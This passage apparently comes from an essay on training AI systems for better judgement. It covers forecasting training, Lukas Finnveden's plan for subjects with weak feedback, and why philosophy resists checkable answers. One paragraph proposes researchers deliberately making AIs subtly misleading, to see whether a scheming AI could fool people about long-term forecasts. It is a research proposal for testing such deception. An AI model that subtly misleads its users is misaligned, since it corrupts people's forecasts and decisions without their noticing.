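The evidence that forecasting practice improves other judgements is much weaker. In the truth-seeking experiments, training on the Brier score improved forecasts. On other subjects and measures, it helped mainly by making the model avoid unwelcome conclusions less. Combining it with the training that rewarded a wide range of considerations worked poorly, although the two skills look complementary. Even within forecasting, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) points out that no model trained on news questions has been tested in expert tournaments or with real money. Training on forecasts also means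 they can't serve as the held-out test described earlier.

### Subjects with weak feedback

Lukas Finnveden argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that understanding the world, which for him includes forecasting, policy, strategy and philosophy, needs different methods from building technology. An engineer usually finds out soon whether a device works, can often describe it with precise mathematics, and can work on it largely in isolation from other problems. Someone asking whether a treaty would prevent a war has weaker feedback, must combine messy evidence from many fields, and has more political bias to correct for. Ways of reaching the truth that work in engineering may therefore work badly for such questions.

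He expects that if developers do nothing about this, they may be able to use all of an AI's ability on goals that are easy to measure, but much less of it on other goals. For example, an AI trained to predict share prices might form interesting theories about the world, but its developers would see only its price predictions.

His plan for forecasting depends on how far ahead the question looks:

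- For tomorrow's news, AIs can write, answer and resolve a vast number of questions. Fine-tuning on these can teach a model rules of thumb that nobody could put into words.
- For events one to twelve months away, there is too little data for that. Developers can still have different systems use different strategies, see which give better forecasts, and teach models those strategies.
- For events more than a year away, he expects no correct answers to train on. People would have to judge the forecasts, so they need to learn beforehand which kinds of argument deserve credit.

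Medium-range forecasts would serve as a "lab" for this, where researchers study which arguments, and which ways of working with an AI, lead people to accurate forecasts. Finnveden wants the lessons in a form that people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. People can consider whether a lesson like that should also apply to the next decade, which they can't do with a 100,000-word prompt that happens to give good results.

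He would also have some researchers make the AIs as subtly misleading as they can. If people who take the AIs' advice then make terrible forecasts without noticing, they should assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about the long term as well.

In Finnveden's plan, people also learn from the checkable questions and use what they learn to judge the others, rather than hoping that the model will extend its good behaviour by itself. The plan still assumes that arguments which work over six months also work over ten years. That seems plausible for many political and economic questions, and researchers could test it with models trained only on old data. The same may not hold across subjects. Performance at forecasting did not correlate with performance at reviewing papers, although that experiment compared only system prompts.

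Philosophy is harder still, because it has no medium-range questions whose answers people can check later. In twelve months, it will be no clearer whether a larger population of less happy people would be better than a smaller, happier one. Researchers could try the method on an old dispute, such as the one over Copernicus, but later observations settled that one. If they instead used a moral question on which people came to agree without such evidence, a high score might mean that the AI had found the truth, or only that it had predicted what people would come to accept.
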